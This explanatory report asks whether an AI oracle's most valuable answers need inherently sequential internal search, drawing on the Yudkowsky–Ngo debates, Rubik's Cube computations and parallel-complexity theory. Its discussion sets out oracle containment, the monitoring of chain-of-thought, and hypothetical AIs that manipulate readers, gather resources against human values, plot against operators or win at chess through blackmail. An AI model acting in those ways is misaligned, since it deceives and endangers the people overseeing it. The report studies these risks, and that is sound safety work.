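# Whether the most valuable questions for an AI oracle demand inherently sequential search

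## What an oracle is and what is claimed about its best answers

An AI oracle is an artificial intelligence system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition comes from *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the most thorough early study of oracles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the debate about oracles took place. The 2012 study was about safety. A system far more intelligent than people could steer the future towards flawed goals, but it has fewer ways of doing so if it can only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

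A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes an oracle in more detail, as a confined machine that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only through text messages. It contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to fulfil their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on their own goals. In a narrow sense, oracles have existed for decades. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book on superintelligence, counts the calculator as one because it far outdoes any human at arithmetic and only answers questions. Calculators worry nobody because people already know a method for every sum they type in. The argument is about oracles that could answer questions for which people have no method.

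### Oracles and tools

These definitions all describe the machine's output and leave open how the machine produces it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the internal process mattered a good deal. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting what he called "tool AI". *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage. His example was Google Maps. As he understood it, the software considers several possible routes, scores each on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change some settings and look at another.

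Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate from an existing data set D which action A would maximise some parameter P. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the intermediate outcomes A would probably cause and which other actions scored well, while an agent carries out A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can have the software summarise the result instead of acting on it, and Karnofsky believed that nearly all modern software allows this separation.

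Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles. In the discussions of oracles that he had read, the machine was an agent with a utility function (a numerical measure of how good an outcome is, which the agent tries to maximize). People hoped either to keep this agent locked in a box or to design its utility function so well that it would answer helpfully of its own accord. Karnofsky's tool has no such standing aim. It scores options when someone asks and shows the scores.

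Other writers distinguish less strictly between tools and oracles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) and renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". Steve Byrnes's post *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* also treats tool AI as one kind of oracle, though he noted in 2022 that the post no longer matched his thinking. Bostrom's book allows for both, since an oracle could be a tool that isn't an agent or a rational agent restricted to answering questions. The broad usage suits a question about how answers are produced because it doesn't assume a particular mechanism. Even Karnofsky's tool compares alternatives before it answers, as Google Maps does when someone asks for directions.

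### The claim

This report examines the claim that an oracle must search and plan internally, one step after another, to give its most valuable answers, such as new engineering designs, long proofs and strategic plans. Its premise is that learned rules of thumb cannot produce such answers.

For engineering designs, Yudkowsky's examples are a nanomachine and a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer. Each position in a protein chain can hold any of twenty standard amino acids, so a chain of 100 positions has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, and almost all of them do nothing useful. Yudkowsky made the general point earlier in *Dreams of Friendliness*, where he described answering as hitting a narrow target in the space of all possible responses.

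Unlike a design, a proof can be checked without a laboratory, but it can still be hard to find. The Rubik's Cube is a small example. Its rules fit on a card, and anyone can check a proposed solution by turning the faces. Yet by Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some starting position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a computer algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a far harder case. One reader included it in a list of test cases in the comments on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised dialogue with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth.

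The oracle in the dialogue is asked for a plan to cure cancer, and the Wentworth character says the hard part is picking a good plan out of an enormous number of bad ones, whether or not the machine ever acts on it. The reader's list also includes a plan for founding a billion-dollar company. Unlike proofs, such plans may need revision before anyone has finished carrying them out, because experiments give unexpected results and competitors respond. Stuart Armstrong raised this point in *Tools versus agents*. He granted that tools seem very effective for finding a route between towns, but he thought an agent would be much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments.

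### Heuristics, search and planning

The claim turns on a contrast between three ways of arriving at an answer, all of them familiar from ordinary life.

A learned heuristic is a pattern acquired from experience that gives an answer in a few fixed steps, without comparing alternatives. For example, a shopper who has bought hundreds of avocados can tell that one is ripe by squeezing it. Search means generating candidate answers, or parts of answers, scoring them, and keeping or extending the better ones. A Scrabble player is searching when they rearrange their tiles into different words, add up the points printed on the tiles for each word, and remember the best one so far. Planning is search over courses of action, scored by their predicted consequences. A driver with four errands is planning when they predict how the afternoon would go under each order and choose one that gets them to the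 pharmacy before it closes.

Google Maps is a planner by this definition, since it scores courses of action by how long they would take. Planning in this sense does not imply desire. Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe a program of this kind as "wanting" anything. A large part of the dispute is whether that holds for far more capable systems.

In practice heuristics and search usually work together. Google Maps does not check every possible route, as Yudkowsky pointed out, because there are far too many. He said that he would start with a standard method called A* (pronounced "A star"). The program keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of

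f = g + h,

where g is the distance covered so far and h is a quick estimate of the distance still to go, such as the straight line to the destination. Suppose one partial route has covered 10 km with 25 km left as the crow flies, and another has covered 14 km with 18 km left. Their values are 35 and 32, so the program extends the second, although it is already the longer. As long as h never overestimates, the first complete route to reach the top of the list is the shortest there is.

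If that takes too long, the programmer can multiply h by a weight w greater than 1, which makes the search more strongly favour places that seem close to the destination. The result may no longer be the shortest route, but it cannot be more than w times as long. With w at 1.5 and a best route of 40 km, the program returns a route of at most 60 km. The estimate h is a heuristic, in this case written by hand. Chess programs also use heuristics, to rate the positions where they stop looking ahead, and in many recent programs those ratings come from training. Few people doubt that an oracle would use heuristics, but the claim is that heuristics alone would not be enough.

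### Total work and serial depth

"One step after another" needs a more exact meaning, which we can illustrate by adding up the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6.

One person can add them in a chain: 3 and 1 make 4, then 8, 9, 14, 23, 25 and finally 31. That takes seven additions, and each must wait for the running total from the one before. Four people can instead add the numbers in pairs at the same time to get 4, 5, 14 and 8. Two of them then add those results in pairs to get 9 and 22, and one person adds the last two to reach 31. There are still seven additions (four, then two, then one), but they now form a tree with three levels.

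Total work is the number of elementary steps, however they are arranged. Serial depth is the length of the longest run of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Both methods have a total work of seven, but the chain has a serial depth of seven and the tree a depth of three. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions either way, yet a tree needs only 20 levels, provided that half a million adders are available for the first.

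The regrouping works because the way additions are grouped doesn't change the sum. Other calculations may not allow this, and computer scientists have a theory of which problems seem not to. The size of a search therefore doesn't determine its depth. 1,000 workers could find the best of 1,000 complete routes by scoring one each and then comparing the scores in pairs, which would take ten rounds. A* search may return the same route, but as it stands it runs largely in sequence, because which partial route it extends next depends on the results of earlier extensions.

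### Forward passes and written reasoning

The distinction matters for present-day AI because of how language models compute. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The text enters the network as numbers. Each layer of the network does arithmetic on the previous layer's results, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

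A model can run a huge number of operations in parallel within a layer, but it must run the layers in order, since layer 40 cannot start until layer 39 has finished. The designers fix the number of layers before training, and a typical model uses the same number for a trivial question as for a very hard one. A forward pass therefore resembles the tree of additions more than the chain, because it can do a great deal of work but only to a limited serial depth. How much search fits within that depth is an empirical question about particular models.

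A model can get past the limit by writing out its reasoning before it answers, which is called its chain of thought. Each forward pass adds one word or fragment to the text, and the next pass takes the longer text as its input. A model adding the eight numbers might write down 4, then 8, then 9, and each later pass could read the running total from the text. The number of dependent steps can then grow with the length of the text, beyond what the layers of a single pass allow.

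### Where the search can happen

Suppose an engineer asks such an oracle for a lighter bracket that will still carry a certain load, and that finding one requires search. The search could happen in four places.

- Within a forward pass. The layers might represent several shapes, compare them and settle on one before the first word of the answer appears. The comparison would exist only as numbers inside the network.
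- In the chain of thought. The model writes down a design, notes that it would buckle, and writes down another.
- In a program that calls the model. The program asks for 200 brackets, runs each through a stress simulator, sends the ten best back with a request for variations, and repeats.
- Among the people who use it. The engineer builds a prototype, sees it crack and returns with a narrower question. Karnofsky's driver, who dislikes a route and changes the settings, is doing this on a small scale.

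The calling program and the people together form the outer loop, deciding what to ask next. A single project can search in all four places at once, and very different mixtures of these searches could produce the same bracket.

Where the search happens matters because people can inspect and stop a search that they can read or run themselves. An engineer who runs the calling program can log every candidate, cap the number of rounds, or require a signature before the next batch. A supervisor can read a chain of thought and interrupt it, although that helps only if the text reflects the computation that produces the answer. A forward pass is much harder to inspect or stop, because it is over in a moment and leaves behind numbers that researchers can so far interpret only in part.

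Some early proposals for controlling oracles are relevant here, although their purpose was containment. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests resetting the oracle after each run, which would prevent certain kinds of long-term plan from forming inside it. Anything the project remembers between questions must then be kept in the outer loop, where people can inspect it. The paper also considers limiting the oracle's vocabulary to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", but notes that people need to ask more follow-up questions when each answer contains less. Limiting the answers therefore moves more of the search steps to the questioner.

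People may be unable to follow a search even when they have access to it. Yudkowsky imagined asking Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, why it recommends a certain pawn move. The true answer is a tree of billions of move sequences, far more than anyone could read. One commenter on *Tools versus agents* was more hopeful, because many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form that people could read, so a programmer could trace and correct the inferences. For faster systems, the commenter suggested using lesser AIs as monitors. Both were writing in 2012 and did not have language models in mind. Still, the chess example shows that people can limit a search they cannot fully read, since any operator can limit how many moves ahead Deep Blue looks.

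## The argument that useful answers need planning inside the oracle

Operators could limit Deep Blue's search because programmers had written it and knew where it was. People who doubt that oracles would be safe expect a far more capable system to be different, because training would have to produce a machine that searches and plans for itself. They think nothing simpler could give the answers people most want. Their argument has four premises.

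1. Valuable answers need search, because learned heuristics alone cannot produce them.
2. The search is sequential. Later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so extra processors cannot do away with a long chain of steps.
3. The search has to run inside the oracle, rather than in a program that calls it or among the people who use it.
4. The search amounts to planning of the kind that makes agents dangerous. A system that chooses actions by their consequences may deceive its operators or gather resources if doing so scores well.

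Each premise can fail while the others hold. A cook who knows thousands of recipes can say what to make with leeks and eggs without searching. Twenty friends looking for a ring in a field do have to search, but they can each search a different strip at the same time. In a game of twenty questions, the search is sequential because a good question depends on the earlier answers, but the questioner does all the searching and the other player only answers yes or no. A sudoku program may search internally, one guess after another, without being dangerous.

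Most writers who make the argument say that valuable answers need search and that strong search is dangerous, but they rarely discuss whether the search has to be sequential. They also tend to assume, without arguing for it, that the search happens inside a single machine that receives a question and returns a finished answer.

### The Rubik's Cube

Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how much an oracle would have to do. People cannot find 20-move solutions with their innate planning ability. To find them, they needed decades of mathematics, a program based on it and a cluster of computers. Yudkowsky concluded that an oracle could only outdo humanity at the Cube if it could carry out original computer science research and write its own code. He claimed that the answer needs search and that the oracle has to do it, but he didn't address whether the steps of that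 search must come one after another.

He was right about unaided people. *CubeTR* (2021) reports that a method popular with human solvers averaged 107 moves over 100 scrambled cubes. But the proof that 20 moves are always enough did not come from one machine running for a long time. *God's Number is 20*, a web page by the four people who completed the proof in 2010, explains how they did it.

They divided the Cube's 43 quintillion positions into about 2.2 billion sets, each small enough to fit in a PC's memory. Turning a cube upside down or reflecting it in a mirror makes it no harder to solve, and arguments like this reduced the sets they had to solve to 55,882,296. Michael Reid had proved in 1995 that one position needs 20 moves, so they accepted any solution of 20 moves or fewer for every other position. Not having to find the shortest solutions made the program about 500 times faster.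 Google donated the computer time, about 35 years' worth for a good desktop PC, and its machines finished in a few weeks.

The team could spread the job so widely because no set depended on the result of another. At the speeds they report, a desktop PC takes about 20 seconds per set, so 55,882,296 PCs, one for each set, could have finished the whole computation in about 20 seconds. The computation therefore had a small serial depth despite the huge amount of total work.

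The research that led up to the computation was much more sequential. Morwen Thistlethwaite proved in 1981 that 52 moves are always enough. Reid cut this to 29 in 1995 by analysing an algorithm of Herbert Kociemba's, and others lowered it in stages to 22 by August 2008. People did this research, and the computers only ran the program that came out of it. If we treat Google's machines as an oracle that answers "Does every position in this set have a solution of 20 moves or fewer?", then people did the research in the outer loop. So although the Cube is good evidence that somebody had to search for a long time, it does little to show that the oracle must do the searching.

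Later programs learned the Cube largely by practice, and they combined heuristics with search. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018), by McAleer and colleagues, paired a neural network with a tree search. It matched or beat Kociemba's hand-written solver on 55% of cubes. For comparison, an exact solver that always finds the shortest solution has to examine 122 billion positions on average for a fully scrambled cube. A successor called DeepCubeA replaced the tree search with a form of weighted A*, which gave shorter solutions in less time, according to *Towards Learning Rubik's Cube with N-tuple-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *CubeTR* puts DeepCubeA's average at 21.5 moves and says that it found the shortest solution 60% of the time. (These programs count a half turn as two moves, and on that count the hardest positions need 26 moves instead of 20.)

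*Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021) combines a heuristic with an adjustable amount of search. Its network estimates how promising each next move is, and beam search keeps the best k partial solutions at every depth. With k at 1, the program follows the move the network rates highest. The experimenters raised k in steps to 262,144. A wider beam means far more total work, but a computer can score all the candidates at one depth together, so a 22-move solution takes 22 rounds whatever the width. *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (2025) uses the same combination on bigger puzzles and stops after 200 rounds if it hasn't found a solution.

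In all these programs, people wrote the search and put the network inside it. An experiment in *CubeBench* (2025) comes closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 first tried each of the six basic moves to learn what it did. It then wrote its own beam search, which scored positions by how many stickers were out of place and kept the best 1,500 at each depth. The program found a four-move solution, applied it and checked that it worked. The scramble was easy and beam search is a textbook method, so this was hardly original research. But the model did write the code, and the search ran in a short program that anyone could read, or edit to change the search width.

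### Shallow patterns and a lot of search

Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, debated the argument at length in September 2021, in written conversations that Nate Soares moderated. Ngo thought people might build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky set a high standard for usefulness by asking what such a system could do to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stock example was designing self-replicating nanomachines to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on.

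Yudkowsky thought that problems like this are search problems. One function gives the result of each possible input, another scores that result, and solving the problem means finding an input whose result scores highly. In protein design, for example, the input is a DNA sequence, the result is what the protein does, and the score is how useful that is. He said he would be learning something new and very exciting about intelligence if such problems turned out not to be search problems.

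He also distinguished between shallow and deep patterns. He saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an enormous collection of memorised shallow patterns. One sign of a shallow pattern is that it fails on cases slightly outside the training data. A deep pattern carries over to quite different problems, as human reasoning carried over from chipping stone handaxes to proving theorems. Yudkowsky compared learning deep patterns to learning to drive a red car, which is hard to do well without also becoming able to drive a blue one. He expected that a system with patterns deep enough for research would be similarly close to having the skills to take over the world.

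But he made an exception for a case in which a machine-readable proof of one theorem, only a little beyond human reach, would be enough to save the world. His example was the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. He thought a shallow system might be able to find such a proof. It would memorise a vast number of proof patterns by practising against itself, and its wide memory and deep search would make up for its poor understanding of mathematics. He wasn't sure it would work, but nothing in his model of intelligence ruled it out. Later in the conversation he added that such a system would need an outer framework to direct the search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. That framework might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself.

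This concession keeps the premise that useful answers need search, but weakens the premises that the search must happen inside the oracle and that it is dangerous. The ABC prover does a lot of search, but much of it happens in a framework outside the learned network, and Yudkowsky thought it plausible that the result would be superhuman at formal proofs without being an agent. This gave him only limited comfort because he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world.

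Yudkowsky considered scientific problems much thornier than proving theorems and asked Ngo to predict why. Between them they named three differences. People have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. Science also requires hypotheses about the real world, so the system has to model it. And much of science requires experiments. Designing an experiment means looking for a set-up that will distinguish two hypotheses, which Yudkowsky counted as planning. He granted that a system that only analysed other people's observations would be less dangerous than one that designed its own experiments, but he thought training might still produce the more active kind by accident.

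### Searches that have already happened

Part of the 2021 conversation complicates the idea that valuable behaviour needs search as it happens. Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex seems to recognise patterns without comparing options. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that even a cat catching a mouse may not do much searching. When the cat misses, small adjustments happen all over its brain, and next time it looks up the adjusted patterns, which are directed at catching mice because earlier failures shaped them. He conceded that this makes it harder to find the goal-directed parts of a cat by looking for the parts that are searching right now.

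If a cat can do this, a neural network can in principle do it too. The search may take place during training and leave behind heuristics that give good answers in a few fixed steps. This may not work for the hardest questions, because a cat can practise on many mice, while a problem like curing cancer offers no comparable practice. Still, a well-optimised answer doesn't prove that any search took place after the question arrived.

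Ngo also asked about a planner that only writes its plans down. Yudkowsky said that a planner for hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer, but would become fully dangerous as soon as someone gave it the real situation as its hypothesis. He argued that the danger comes from a search strong enough to find effective plans, whatever machinery does the searching. His example was a mindless time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips, and which would still kill its builders if that led to more paperclips.

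Ngo replied that even if helping and manipulating the reader are the same kind of thing to a planner, training might make helping much more common. He wondered whether a system could spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. This answer is sound, but it doesn't settle how far training could reduce the 1%.

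### Search without an agent

In 2022 the LessWrong user Raemon tried to explain Yudkowsky's side in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the dialogue with John Wentworth. The Wentworth character asks us to imagine a list of all possible plans to cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. No agent has chosen any of them. He claims that most plans near the top still involve getting resources, usually in ways that conflict with human values, because human values are complicated and most ways of getting resources ignore them.

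Raemon suggests that a careful researcher could read the plans and reject the bad ones. The Wentworth character thinks that hardly any plan works, and that people wrongly imagine an oracle producing 100 plans of which perhaps half are reasonable. On this account, the search remains difficult even without the agent. The dialogue asserts that valuable plans need search and that strong search is dangerous, but it doesn't address whether the search is sequential.

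One commenter asked why it should matter whether one plan in a hundred is good or one in ten billion. Picking out a plan takes about 7 yes-or-no choices in the first case and 33 in the second, which doesn't seem a great difference. Another commenter objected that judging a single plan may take ten hours. At that rate, judging ten billion plans would take one person more than 11 million years, and a million people more than 11 years.

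The first commenter answered that nobody would sample blindly. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people choose which attempts looked more like one, starting long before any attempt succeeded. Comparisons like these let a program move towards better plans. Neither commenter put it this way, but they can also make a search sequential. Improving plans by comparison takes far fewer judgements than blind sampling, but each new batch has to wait for the verdict on the last, whereas a million people can sample blindly at the same time.

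In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that systems that can act will outperform pure question-answerers even at answering questions, because deciding what to compute is a kind of action. A network may choose which parts of its input to attend to, how long to work on a hard case, what to look up and which data to learn from next. Branwen argues that learning to make these choices well uses the same methods as learning to act in the world.

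The essay cites a result about how many examples a learner needs to reach a given error ε. In a simple setting, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε if the examples arrive at random, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. Suppose a chemist wants to find a glue's melting point to the nearest degree, and knows it is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Testing temperatures at random might take on the order of a thousand tests. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The random tests could all run at the same time, given enough ovens, but the ten must run in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before.

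That makes Branwen's essay the best support among these writings for the idea that good search is sequential, though it is weaker support for the idea that such search is dangerous. If attending to part of an input counts as an action, practically every modern language model acts all the time, and so does the chemist's melting-point routine. Branwen does warn that a powerful tool's internal planners could find dangerous strategies. But choosing the next temperature to test doesn't require any aim beyond finding the melting point, so it takes a separate argument to show that this kind of search could lead to dangerous strategies.

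Branwen also has an economic argument for agents, which applies wherever the search runs. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. Competitors will be tempted to remove the person. This suggests that people might move a search inside the machine even when it could stay outside.

### The work an answer saves

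None of these writers says exactly why a valuable answer should need a lot of computation. The IBM physicist Charles Bennett had offered a reason in *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), when he suggested that the value of a message lies in the work its sender has done and its receiver does not have to repeat. A record of a million coin tosses contains a lot of information but saves nobody any work. A table of the planets' positions for the next century contains little more information than the laws of motion and the planets' starting positions, but it spares its owner a long calculation.

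Bennett called this quality logical depth. For a message x, he defined it as

D(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − |p*| < s }.

Here U is a general-purpose computer, p is a program that makes it print x, and T(p) is the time the program takes. |p| is the program's length, and p* is the shortest program that would print p. The condition requires p to be within s bits of the shortest possible length. Without this condition, a program could contain the whole table of planets and print it immediately, so every message would look shallow.

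If the most valuable answers are deep in this sense, producing them takes a lot of computing. But Bennett's measure counts the steps of a machine that takes them one at a time, so it does not separate total work from serial depth. The 20-move proof, for example, took 35 years of computing, which enough machines could have done in seconds. The measure also counts work done in advance. Someone who owns the table of planets can look up Mars in a moment because the printer's computer did the work last year. In a mathematical counterpart to Yudkowsky's cat, Bennett proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn shallow material into something deep. This implies that a network giving a deep answer in a few steps must have got the depth from its training.

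Many valuable answers depend more on wide knowledge than on long calculation. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the blood vessels in the fingers narrow in the cold. Some researchers had found that fish oil makes blood less viscous and others had found that people with Raynaud's have unusually viscous blood, but the two groups didn't read each other's papers. An oracle that had read both sets of papers might make the connection from memory. Even if it had to search, it could compare thousands of pairs of findings at the same time.

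Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a more technical case, AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of folded proteins. Yudkowsky said he had expected superintelligent machines to solve protein folding, but could not have told anyone in advance that a system with less than human general intelligence would do it by 2021. He added that if designing nanomachines posed no new kind of difficulty, people could perhaps do it safely with a later version of AlphaFold. He did not believe this, but it could turn out either way for a particular design problem.

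In 2019, Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes on LessWrong for good questions to put to an oracle. He specified two designs. A "counterfactual" oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it has nothing to gain by manipulating the reader. A "low-bandwidth" oracle must pick its answer from a short list.

Bennett's formula works poorly for the short list. It rates any very short message as shallow, because a program can simply print it. Yet the name of the one drug in ten that works could be worth billions, and testing the other nine would have taken years. Bennett's informal idea about saved work fits this case better than his formula does. An oracle might also pick the right drug from learned patterns, without planning.

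The counterfactual design suits predictions that people can later compare with events. Some of these predictions would require the oracle to solve a hard problem. Suppose we ask what a group of mathematicians will publish on such a problem next year. If they are going to publish a proof, an oracle that predicts it in full has to come up with the proof. Predicting next year's wheat harvest doesn't require this, though the question has the same form. We can therefore infer little from a question's form about how much search the answer needs.

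### Ngo's substitutions

Ngo was the reader whose list of test cases appeared in the comments on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. He proposed replacing "cure cancer" throughout the dialogue with other tasks:

- beat a chess grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis
- found a billion-dollar company
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
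- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match what people want)
- take over the galaxy.

The argument has the same form for each task, but it is plainly wrong about chess, since people have built programs that beat grandmasters and have no other goals. Ngo thought it very likely fails for the poem and guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant that it works for the galaxy. He wanted to know what makes it hold for some tasks and not others, and whether it holds for curing cancer. Humans need to be strongly goal-directed to cure cancer, but evolution never made us good at abstract thinking, which is why machines beat us so easily at chess. A less goal-directed system might beat us at curing cancer too.

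One commenter answered that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while running a company involves dealing with customers and competitors. Ngo said this made sense except for where it put the threshold, and asked why danger should begin with the first AI that can do this task, rather than one half as hard or ten times as hard.

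Another commenter argued that an AI has to outwit its competitors to build a real product in a crowded industry, and that it could then easily notice that it could outwit people in general. The commenter thought this would happen above some level of task difficulty, but admitted that nobody knows exactly what that level is.

Others pointed out that a chess program's task is bounded. Its world consists of board positions, and its programmers can state its goal exactly and confine it to legal moves. They can likewise confine a theorem prover to valid steps. An AI that knows about the wider world might instead try to win at chess by lobotomising the grandmaster it is playing, or by hinting that it knows about his affair. Ngo agreed that more agent-like systems would do better at these tasks, but he claimed that a system can do very well without being so agent-like, so selecting for good performance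 need not produce an agent-like system.

This last point also explains Ngo's answer to people who described what an all-powerful optimiser would do if asked to win at chess. Such a system would be dangerous whatever the task, so describing it is of little help in predicting what the first system able to do a given task would be like. Ngo compared this to watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans took over without solving it because their intelligence leans towards building civilisations. Training that leans towards science might produce an AI that could solve such problems before it could take over the world.

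The replies make a good case that boundaries matter, but they don't show that curing cancer must lie outside them. A commenter suggested that some version of the problem might be narrow enough for a specialised AI, and Soares thought cancer might be curable through an enormous amount of fast trial and error. His main reply was that many plans are too large to write down in advance, which applies more to advice given over time than to single answers. Until someone identifies which features of a task require a system to plan like an agent, the premise about danger has to be argued task by task.

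### Reasoning models and the expectations of 2021

In 2021 Yudkowsky noted that people could run MuZero, one of DeepMind's game-playing programs, at a greater search depth, but couldn't do the same with GPT-3. This was partly why he doubted that dangerous AI would look much like GPT-3. He expected it to have some dial that people could turn up to make it more powerful.

Language models have since gained such a dial. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of thought, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. These models often do better on hard problems when they write for longer, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation. But they are still layered networks that first learn by predicting text, and he had suspected that adding more layers would not be enough to reach general intelligence. Developers added reinforcement learning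 as well as scale, so we can't tell from these models whether he was right about that.

Ngo imagined an AI scientist that reasons well for hours or days and then loses its train of thought, because nobody had trained it to keep going for longer. Early language models did have this problem, and later ones became more persistent only with further training, which fits his view that traits like this depend on what people train for. But developers have had strong commercial reasons to train for them, as Branwen's essay predicted. So a system that only answers questions may be possible, but companies may not choose to build it.

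The models also differ from the shallow mathematician in Yudkowsky's concession. He pictured a network that held memorised patterns and a separate framework that directed the search. A reasoning model can try an approach, detect that it fails and try another within its own chain of thought, so the same network supplies both the patterns and much of the direction. For its work on the Cube, GPT-5 instead moved the search into a separate program. The same model can do either, depending on the task and the tools people give it.

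## Which searches are sequential and which are only large

Wherever an oracle runs its search, whether in its own text or in a separate program, the same limit on speed applies. If the search has total work W and serial depth D, then the time T that it takes on p processors, counted in rounds of one step each, satisfies

T ≥ max(W/p, D).

The bound includes W/p because p processors can take at most p steps per round. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) call this part the speedup equation in their textbook *Limits to Parallel Computation*. The bound includes D because a chain of D dependent steps takes D rounds, however many processors are available.

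Suppose W is 10¹² and p is 10⁶, so that W/p is a million rounds. If D is 1,000, the search can finish in about that time. A scheduler can sort the steps into 1,000 levels so that each step depends only on earlier levels. A level with w steps takes at most w/p + 1 rounds, so the whole search takes at most W/p + D = 1,001,000 rounds. If D is 10⁹, the same trillion steps take at least a billion rounds. At a million rounds per second, that is about 17 minutes instead of one second. More processors won't help, and cutting them from a million to 1,000 would at most double the time.

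Evidence that an answer needs a large search is therefore evidence only about W, and we need separate evidence about D to claim that the search must be sequential.

### Problems that seem to have no shallow solution

Greenlaw and colleagues introduce the theory with a story about a company that makes an imaginary product called a "bandersnatch". The company's algorithm turns an n-word specification directly into the best possible design in about n³ steps. A typical 15,000-word specification takes about a month, so the company buys a parallel computer to speed up the work.

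To sort 1,000 items on the new machine, a programmer gives each pair of items its own processor, which records which of the two is larger. An item's place in the order is the number of items smaller than it, and a tree of additions can count these in ten levels. A million processors therefore finish in about 11 rounds, whereas one processor would need about 10,000 steps. But after weeks of trying, the programmer finds no similar method for bandersnatch design.

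A problem is in the class P if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the length of the input. It is also in the class NC if circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. For an input of a million items, log n (to base 2) is about 20 and its square is about 400. Sorting is in NC. A problem is inherently sequential if it is in P but not in NC.

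The best candidate for such a problem is finding the output of the last gate in a circuit of logic gates, given the wiring diagram and the inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. One processor can work through the gates in order. Many processors can evaluate all the gates in a level at the same time, but they must still take the levels in order. A circuit with a million gates may have 100,000 levels, and nobody knows a general way to rearrange deep circuits into shallow ones.

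In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that this problem is as hard to parallelise as anything in P. Computers consist of logic gates, so we can turn any polynomial-time computation into a circuit by copying the machine's wiring once for each time step. This conversion is shallow, so a shallow method for evaluating all circuits would give a shallow method for every problem in P. Problems with this property are called P-complete, and Greenlaw and colleagues list about 140 of them. One is maximum flow, the problem of sending as much as possible through a network of pipes.

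Most computer scientists believe that P-complete problems are inherently sequential, but nobody has proved this for any of them. The best known general methods for speeding up a sequential program reduce T steps to about T/log T or √T, depending on the type of parallel machine, and they require an exponential number of processors.

P-complete problems count as inherently sequential in theory, but in practice they can still run much faster on a computer with many processors. A circuit of a million gates might have 1,000 levels of 1,000 gates each, which 1,000 processors can evaluate in about 1,000 rounds. Greenlaw and colleagues point out that a method taking √n rounds is faster than one taking (log n)⁴ rounds until n reaches about 13 trillion.

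### Planning with and without chance

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, applied this theory to planning. In a Markov decision process, the planner has a list of situations and the actions available in each, and knows each action's penalty and how likely it is to lead to each next situation. They proved that finding the best policy is P-complete, whether the process stops after a set number of moves or goes on forever. If each action has only one possible outcome, however, a shallow method can find the best policy.

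Suppose a warehouse robot can be in any of 1,000 places, and we want the fastest route of 1,024 moves between every pair. We can combine the fastest one-move routes into the fastest two-move routes by trying every place as the midpoint. Repeating this doubles the length each time, so ten doublings reach 1,024 moves. Each doubling takes a billion additions, but we can do them all at once.

This trick fails if the robot's wheels sometimes slip. We can no longer pick a midpoint, because we don't know where the robot will be, and the best first move depends on how good each possible later position is. The usual method works backwards from the last move, one move at a time, so it takes 1,024 rounds.

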